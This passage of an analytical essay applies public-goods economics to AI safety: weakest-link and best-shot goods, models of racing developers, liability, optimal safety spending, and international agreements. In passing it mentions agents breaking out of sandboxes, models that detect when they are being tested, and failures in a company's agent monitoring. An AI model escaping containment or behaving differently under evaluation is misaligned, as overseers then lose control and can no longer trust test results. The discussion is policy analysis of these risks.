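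That history should make us less optimistic about asteroids. In theory, a country will provide the best effort alone if its benefit exceeds the full cost. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, objects that leaders would still rather have another capable country pay. If no country gains enough to act alone, several have to share the cost. Under the maximum rule, one of the ten countries would supply 10 units and the rest nothing. It would be efficient for one country to supply 100 units, but that country would spend 100 on something worth only 46 to itself. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is generally worse under the maximum rule than under the sum rule, and milder under the minimum rule.

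Governments have pooled their money for some projects of this kind, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion reactor ITER. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on both, with large computing resources, leading researchers, and access to models through agreements with their developers. Pooling also affects who controls the result. If only one country could deflect an asteroid, it would choose the method and the acceptable risk of error for everybody. Similarly, a company that discovers a safety method on its own can decide who else may use it.

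### Three developers

Suppose three developers build frontier models. Two are careful, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The third is careless and has a 10% chance. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

joint risk = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 11.8%

If both careful developers halve their own risk, the joint risk falls only to 10.9%. If the careless developer halves its risk, the joint risk falls to 6.9%. Halving the careless developer's risk reduces the joint risk 11 times as much as halving the risk of one careful developer.

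Under a strict minimum rule, the careful developers' extra work would achieve nothing. Here it achieves a little, so the example is a softened weakest link. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for such intermediate cases, in which the contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and each has a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, it is the strict minimum. Weights that fall gradually give a softened weakest link, in which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls these "weaker-link" goods and finds that they lead to a single equilibrium, whereas the strict minimum allows many, including some with very low contributions.

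The example assumes that halving a risk is about equally hard for all three developers. Removing one percentage point of risk has nearly the same effect whichever developer does it, lowering the joint risk by 0.98 points for the careless developer and 0.89 for a careful one. The careless developer matters more because it has ten points to remove, and because it probably hasn't taken the easy measures that the others took long ago.

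The risks may not be independent either. If all three developers relied on the same flawed safeguard, their failures would tend to coincide. In the extreme case, the careful developers would fail only in years when the careless one failed too. The joint risk would then be 10%, and the careful developers couldn't lower it. If the risks were independent, ten more developers with a 1% risk each would raise the joint risk from 11.8% to 20.2%, so a regulator couldn't concentrate on the worst company and ignore the rest.

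Careful companies have a strong interest in making a careless one safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, for instance by provoking harsh regulation after a disaster. It adds that making AI companies collectively liable for part of the damage would make this shared problem more explicit. Aid worked for smallpox because the countries with the last cases lacked money and staff. It would probably be less useful here, because a company that can build a frontier model can usually afford to make it safer and needs an incentive more than aid.

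### The rule for each stage of a model's life

The same rules can apply to the measures that govern a model from training to retirement. The table's classifications are debatable because several measures combine features of two rules.

| Stage | Measure | Closest rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Holding back from larger training runs | Mutual restraint | Rivals may continue |
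| Training | Discovering an alignment method | Best shot | Deciding who pays and who controls it |
| Testing and internal use | Evaluating models and confining agents | Softened weakest link | The least careful developer |
| Every stage | Protecting the weights | Weakest link | The least secure copy |
| After release | Sharing incident data | Sum | Free riding |
| Retirement | Withdrawing widely copied weights | Weakest link | Finding every copy |

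A developer that holds back from training a larger model gives up income, while a rival that continues can still cause the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, describes this as a collective-action problem. Restraint by one company can still help, as when OpenAI's pause removed the risk from training its most capable models for 11 days in autumn 2026. But a long pause would protect the world much better, and cost OpenAI less, if its rivals paused too and each could be sure the others weren't cheating.

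Calling such restraint a public good also assumes that people want it. Anomaly criticises Barrett for classing bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, since many people may disagree with the bans or have no opinion. He distinguishes outcomes that people collectively desire from those a moral theory deems desirable. Slower scaling would delay useful abilities as well as dangerous ones, so a country that thinks the risk is small could reasonably see it as a loss.

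The search for an alignment method is a best-shot problem because one success is enough. If progress came through hundreds of small improvements, research would be closer to total effort. Testing and confinement follow the pattern of the three developers. Good tests at one company make its own models safer, but they don't stop another company's agents from leaving their sandbox.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. If the developer, a cloud provider and an outside tester each hold a copy, the model is only as secure as the least protected copy, however much the other holders spend on security. The weakest-link rule applies less strictly between companies, because the company that is easiest to steal from may have a less capable model.

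Incident data is closest to a total-effort good. Each report adds to what developers and regulators know, and a company that stays silent leaves a gap without making the other reports worthless. But the hundredth report of the same failure adds little, and one early warning about a serious new flaw may be worth more than all of that year's routine reports. Companies are tempted to free ride, and they also face the simpler coordination problem of agreeing on a common format.

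Withdrawing widely copied weights is the strictest kind of weakest-link problem, since anyone with a single surviving copy can make more. It is also harder than eradicating smallpox. Barrett lists effective diagnosis and surveillance among the conditions for eradicating a disease, but a copy on a private disk shows no outward signs, so the practical time to act is before the weights are published.

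### Comparing two earlier classifications

Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety into three pathways: aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best shots. They suggest that countries could develop safety assessment standards through aggregate effort, as happened with the regulation of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If companies can easily move, the laxest jurisdiction matters most, so the standards, once written, work more like a weakest link.

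Their own weakest-link example is basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or use AI. This fits the three-developer example but covers nearly the whole world. For frontier training, the weakest link is more likely to be one of a few well-funded companies than a poor country that uses their products. Misuse of open-weight models is different, because the user could be anywhere.

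Blomquist and colleagues have no separate pathway for mutual restraint, which was central to an earlier essay by AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts imagined governments developing AI far more capable than any human. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. Mutual restraint meant that no country would seize the benefits for itself. AI Impacts also warned that fear of a rival's success could start a race in which countries neglected safety, and suggested a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

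Companies now lead AI development, so the essay's assumption about governments doesn't hold today. Its emphasis on restraint still seems right, because a race can undo the effects of the other measures. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem only if there were no race.

### Discovery and adoption

Both classifications treat technical breakthroughs in safety as best shots. That fits how people discover a method, but the method reduces risk only where someone uses it. Suppose one of the two careful developers discovers a technique that cuts any developer's risk to a tenth.

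| Who adopts the technique | Joint risk per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.8% |
| Only its discoverer | 11.0% |
| Both careful developers | 10.2% |
| Only the careless developer | 3.0% |
| All three | 1.2% |

If the two careful developers use the technique and the careless one doesn't, the world gets only about 15% of the possible reduction in risk. Discovery follows the maximum rule, but adoption follows a softened weakest-link rule. Blomquist and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that countries should ensure that solutions can spread around the world, but a developer may be able to use a solution and still choose not to.

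Polio shows the same difference. Researchers in the United States developed two vaccines, with money from a private charity, the March of Dimes, that people around the world could then use. But eradicating the disease required every country to eliminate it, and decades later wild polioviruses still survived in places such as the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

For many present-day harms from AI, adoption seems to be the greater obstacle. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an opinion post by one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that most best practices are basic ideas known from the start, and that companies under competitive pressure will adopt them only if someone enforces them.

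Discovery still matters for preventing loss of control, because the law can't make careless developers adopt a reliable method until someone has found one. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for research into tests that work even when a model detects them, and into ways of checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

Some discoveries can protect people without the careless developer's help. A tool that quickly finds and repairs software flaws makes a hospital's network harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but a buyer may look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening also has a weakest link. The *Singapore Consensus* added society's resilience to its main research areas in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

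Researchers can also make a method easier to adopt. Barrett suggests that once enough countries use a new technology, others may find it in their own interest to follow, without enforcement. A safety method is more likely to spread this way if it costs little. A much cheaper version of OpenAI's monitoring that caught slightly fewer problems might prevent more harm overall if a careless developer adopted it who would otherwise not monitor its agents at all.

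## Competition between developers and the undersupply of safety

Public-goods theory predicts that a developer will spend less time on a model's safety before release than everyone would like, because its rivals and the public share the benefit. The developer may also hurry because it fears losing customers to a rival during the delay. Economists have modelled both incentives and disagree about whether companies could slow down without a government to make them.

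### The first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can save time by skimping on precautions. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choices, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Enmity matters because a team that would see a rival's victory as a disaster has less to lose from an accident.

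More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other. A team that learns it is slightly behind may try to catch up by taking fewer precautions. But the teams in this model choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to a rival that slows down by slowing down too. Real companies see each other's releases and can change their plans.

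### Why three developers would race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the shared danger and the fear of losing to a rival in one model. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between serving customers and research that makes models more capable. Each developer chooses one share for capability research and keeps it throughout the period.

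A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Having a capable model in use carries some danger every month, and each step to a more capable one adds danger because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger:

monthly hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

In the main calculation, a year of safety research adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives researchers more time before each new level, but it also exposes the world to the current level's hazard for longer. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

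If a common rule set the same research share for all three developers, they would gain from further delay until the value of a month fell to 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A developer choosing on its own stops much sooner, when the value of a month reaches this hurdle:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

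The term N × r reflects the public-goods problem. A developer that waits alone bears the full loss from its delay but removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. The much larger term comes from competition for the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so each developer has a strong reason to hurry, although one of them would win the prize even if none of them hurried.

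| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers choose separately, but a head start doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
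| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest and the public-goods problem multiply each other's effects, so how much each explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which leaves only 6 points for the public-goods problem. Removing the public-goods problem first cuts the chance to 33%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Paying developers for the benefits their safety work brings to others would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

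In this model, one careful developer can't reduce the risk much alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers.

More safety research helps, but developers partly cancel the benefit by racing. In the model, if each developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, it would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4.1%. The racing developers would have no compute left for customers, which no real company could accept. This is possible in the model only because it leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period.

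Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish reaches foreign rivals.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements about a scenario rather than findings. Gan then assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and set κ at the value that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this hard, and how much a common rule could change, but it can't show that companies really do race this hard.

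Some results hold under different assumptions. If a race at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would still lower that chance to 3.8%. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the rule would extend it to 84 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But in the 25% case, competition explains only 44% of the gap on average, making the public-goods problem the larger cause.

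If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits the assumed race, because impatience and the public-goods problem are enough to push developers past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. These aren't directly comparable with Gan's figure, which applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens, but someone who accepts them has less reason to blame the contest. No value of κ fits if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, either.

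The benefit of delay depends most on whether safety researchers can use the extra time. If they learned nothing, neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow progress. The main calculation assumes that safety researchers learn at a steady rate whatever the capability of current models, and that half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power. This assumption probably overstates the benefit of a long delay, because some safety problems may be impossible to study until the models that have them exist. A rule that left 0.06% of compute for capability research for more than five years would also be close to a ban. The 12-month limit on delay is easier to imagine, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

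The common rule in this model also isn't the best rule for society, because it maximises only the developers' joint payoff. That payoff excludes the deaths and losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry, which would justify more caution, and the public's gains from better AI, which would justify less caution.

### When companies can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

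A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a lower rate, β. Whether the firms race or keep pace with safety depends on the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous a race starting at the threshold would be.

| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
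| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race in which both firms always go at full speed |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. If both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from the other's, so the benefit depends on α − β. A firm that already faces a racing rival considers only what its own speed would add, so only α matters. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, so that safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore has a second benefit, because it makes firms willing to restrain themselves at lower levels of danger.

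Between the two limits, the firms face the same trust problem as the ten countries under the minimum rule. Suppose α, β and g are again 2, 1 and 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, and both firms start at the safety threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, each would earn 0.40 per unit of its initial profit if they paced together and 0.34 if they raced. But a firm earns less by slowing down if its rival always races. In their example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it waits for such a rival to catch up and 0.3448 if it races at once.

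Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone breaks the agreement, but only if they notice a violation soon enough. A developer can make progress on internal models for months before its rivals see a released product, and by then it has a lead that the threat can't take away. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend placing external evaluators inside the companies, where they could report on unreleased models. OpenAI's autumn pause shows why this would help. The company resumed training three weeks before announcing it, so a rival that had paused in sympathy would have needlessly stayed paused for those three weeks.

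Two months earlier, the same economists reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). They assume that a firm that stops developing the technology cannot resume, and that the danger comes from development rather than use. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point, but that point may be far beyond a safe one. In one of their examples, the formulas imply a total disaster risk of 22% if the firms always split the market equally. If the firm with the better technology gets a larger share, the firms may continue until the risk reaches 78%.

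If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is low, and each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that will never stop, every equilibrium has this outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

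### Why the models disagree

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes conditions under which it would. The conclusions differ mainly because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period and can't punish a rival that speeds up. The prize and the end of the danger also come at a fixed point in Gan's model, so nothing afterwards could deter a cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits indefinitely and can respond at any time. They also have a completely safe path, as long as someone can tell where the safety threshold lies.

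Real competition has features of both models. Companies adjust to each other, which supports the hopeful model. But there are more than two of them, they hide part of their progress, and nobody can measure the distance between an AI model's capabilities and a safe level. If one developer expects to automate research before the others and gain a permanent lead, the threat of a later race won't deter it. Voluntary pacing seems possible if companies have frequent, reliable information about each other, and unlikely otherwise.

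In all the models, firms race if they believe the danger is low. A single developer that is optimistic about the risk could therefore disrupt an arrangement that all the others want to keep, even if that developer fully understood the incentives.

### What companies have said and done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all competitors would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* quotes his answer, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both described a trust problem, in which each company would slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same.

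A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could defend the change by citing a result like Gan's, in which one developer's restraint achieves little. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The change is strong evidence that competition affects safety policy, because Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious and had made the original promise voluntarily.

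In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If both companies keep their word, they will partly address hidden progress, the obstacle Fudenberg and Koh consider important. Neither company promised to slow down unilaterally.

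By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Critics reply that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company loses little by calling for a rule that doesn't exist yet and could gain a lot if that rule held back its challengers. Protecting profits is a less convincing explanation for why so many employees would publicly ask for limits on their own work.

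The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Gan describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

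The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text, lawmakers may later turn its steps into law. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it leaves the race between developers unchanged and can lower the risk only by improving safety work. Even if audits made safety research more productive, developers in the model would respond by going faster, which would offset roughly 26% to 34% of the gain. The accord may still be worth having, because Gan's model doesn't cover how well audits catch mistakes such as those in OpenAI's monitoring system.

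Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow down would raise more, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Gan argues that US authorities could treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Companies would probably need some assurance of this from the government before trying to slow down together.

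### Reputation and liability

Competition doesn't always make companies less careful. In Tsoy's model, firms invest in safety when their own customers would notice the mistakes. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. A company that ignored incidents like those that led to the pauses could expect investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when few laws required them to.

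These incentives are strongest for harm that people can see and trace to one company. A firm can't build a good reputation for preventing a catastrophe that nobody knows it prevented. Liability would also do little to deter the worst outcomes, because in both Gan's model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm already loses everything it has in a catastrophe, and a court can't take more than that.

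Liability could still help if it applied earlier. If a developer had to pay heavily whenever its agents broke out of a sandbox, it would have a reason to improve its containment while the damage was still small. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms bear any of society's losses. But courts and regulators would need to hear about such incidents, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach.

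### How much safety would be worth

The race models describe why companies might spend too little on safety, but not how much would be enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value that US government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that comes to more than 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes, for comparison, that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

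People should pay that much only if the money actually reduces the risk, so Jones adds a term for effectiveness. If s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first assumes, cautiously, that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

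Jones's fuller model covers ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a risk of 1%, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table gives Jones's results for risks of 0.5% and 1%, and figures calculated from his formula for the other risks.

| Risk of extinction without any spending | Best annual spending |
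|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nothing |
| 0.3% | About 3% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 2% | About 23% of GDP |

Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%, so two people who both consider the risk tiny could disagree about whether to spend anything. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of them, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average justified spending was more than 8% of GDP, and most combinations justified at least 1%. Some justified none, mainly those with a low risk and ineffective methods of reducing it.

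The best level of spending also depends on other assumptions. Klement reports two more of Jones's results in *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best level would be 5.9%. If people also valued the lives of future generations, it would rise to 29.5%. The main calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any particular view about the distant future.

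The weakest part of Jones's model is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars lowers the chance of extinction. The first billion would probably achieve more than the hundredth, and there may be too few trained researchers to use such sums well. The model therefore gives better support for the claim that a small risk can justify a large budget than for any particular budget.

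*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It finds that, even with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk entirely. No available measure would do that, so the result is an upper limit on what people should pay, whereas Jones tries to work out what they should spend on imperfect measures.

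Actual spending appears to be far lower. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimates that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, roughly 3,000 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. McAleese used grant databases, which would miss most of what companies spend on their own safety staff and computing power, including what they spend on monitoring their agents. Safety and capability research also overlap, so it is hard to say which work counts as safety. Even if the true figure were 100 times the estimate, it would be about $10 billion, one thirtieth of what Jones considers justified in most of his scenarios. On another measure, *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI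 publications are about safety.

Jones's figures also show why developers can't fill this gap from self-interest. If some 340 million Americans would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, they would together pay about $34 trillion, far more than any developer could lose by going out of business. Even developers that coordinated perfectly would not account for most of that loss.

By Jones's estimates, the United States would gain from spending 1% of its GDP on reducing AI risk even if no other country contributed, so it could form a privileged group by itself. Free riding between countries therefore can't fully explain why spending is so low. Officials may believe that the risk is below 0.25%, doubt that money would reduce it, or expect the companies to pay. An agreement to share the costs would not, by itself, change any of those beliefs.

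## International agreements: participation, verification and enforcement

If countries acting separately supply too little AI safety, they could all gain from an agreement to supply more. But a country may gain even more by staying out while the others contribute, or by signing and then cheating in secret. Countries can also increase supply without an agreement. A government can regulate its own companies, and the United States might gain from a large safety budget even if it paid alone. Countries need an agreement mainly for what none of them can do by itself, such as slowing down a rival's developers. Because no authority can force a state to join or obey, such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it.

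### Why stable agreements tend to be small

Economists usually test an agreement for two kinds of stability. It is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. In the standard model, the members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

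Suppose ten countries can each make some effort to reduce a shared danger. One unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, whoever makes it, but each further unit costs its maker more:

net benefit to a country = total effort of all countries − (own effort)² / 2

A country acting alone puts in 1 unit of effort, because the burden of any further effort would exceed the benefit to that country. Members of an agreement also take into account the benefits to one another, so each puts in 3 units in an agreement of three countries and 10 in an agreement of ten.

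| Members | Total effort | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

The largest stable agreement has three members. Each gets a net benefit of 11.5 and would get the same if it left the other two, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country won't join, because it gets 15.5 outside and would get only 14 inside. If all ten belonged, a country that left would lose 18 in benefits and save 49.5 in costs.

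An agreement among three countries achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. That share would be 45% if the world had only five countries, and 0.1% if it had a hundred. Barrett similarly found in 1994 that an agreement could attract many members mainly when full cooperation would add little to what they would do anyway. When the possible gains are large, a big agreement demands so much from each member that a country saves a lot by leaving. Grabisch and colleagues report that agreements in such models typically have two or three members. Models with more varied countries can produce larger agreements, but only by including countries that contribute little.

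These results depend on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In the table, the other countries continue with somewhat less effort. A country that expected the whole agreement to collapse would compare 50 with 9.5 and stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, in which a farsighted country considers who else might leave or join in response. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, didn't end it, so governments have some reason to expect others to continue.

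### Thresholds, trade and market access

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. If the ten countries required everyone to join, a country that refused would get 9.5 instead of 50. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe, because if one country refused, the other nine could still get 41.5 each by going ahead, and the country that refused would get 81.5. Requiring unanimity also gives every country a veto. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a lower threshold of 11 ratifications, from countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption.

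The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Suppose a country loses 4 units for each member's market that is closed to it. A country that left the agreement of ten would gain 31.5 units by free riding but lose 36 because the nine remaining members would close their markets to it. The same penalty would persuade a fourth country to join the first three. This calculation leaves out the trade the members themselves would lose, which could make them reluctant to carry out the threat.

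Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no agreement with serious emission cuts was stable without penalties, but small tariffs could keep a large one stable. This ties a public good, a stable climate, to a club good, access to members' markets without the tariff.

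Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr applied a similar idea to AI in October 2026. Under their proposal, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would give companies access to their combined markets only if the companies tested models before deployment and accepted independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

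One advantage of this plan is that middle powers could start it without permission from the United States or China. It would work best on companies that sell access to a closed model, since they have revenue to lose. It would have less effect on open-weight models, which people can download from abroad. Companies also sometimes give up a large market, as OpenAI and Anthropic have by restricting access in China. They might also doubt that a country would shut out a leading model, since its own hospitals and businesses would lose access. The members could also ask for evidence about training and internal use, which a test just before deployment wouldn't cover.

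### When one country restrains itself

Free riding matters less if an agreement needs only two countries. By the formula above, two countries would each get 2 if they kept an agreement and 1.5 without one. But a country that secretly cut its effort from 2 units to 1 while the other kept its promise would get 2.5. For the United States and China, hidden cheating may therefore be a bigger obstacle than open refusal.

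Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the earlier race model from developers to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, as knowledge from the leader's research reaches it. Diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

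catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ = 13.2% and u = 3.9, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In the full model, where research speeds up, the follower also catches up in 12 months, and diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

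A leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In the model, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause for a year. The main benefit of an agreement is that both can pause for longer. A joint pause lowers the chance to 7% if it lasts two years and to 2.3% if it lasts three.

These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it can then protect the rest of the world. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes, a joint 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79%. Most of the estimated benefit of a joint pause therefore depends on the first assumption, which nobody can test today.

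A rule that makes one country's developers safer can increase the global risk. In Gan's calculation, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a racing follower catch up, so the global chance of a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. The common rule that worked best for three developers in the earlier model, which allots 0.06% of compute to capability research, would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 14 months.

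Politicians might not use even the year that the model allows. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies' lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that none of them had a clear answer. Qian argues that the fear of China is based on misleading evidence as well as measured capabilities. If so, a larger lead might not make Americans more willing to slow down.

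### The critical window of 6.89 months

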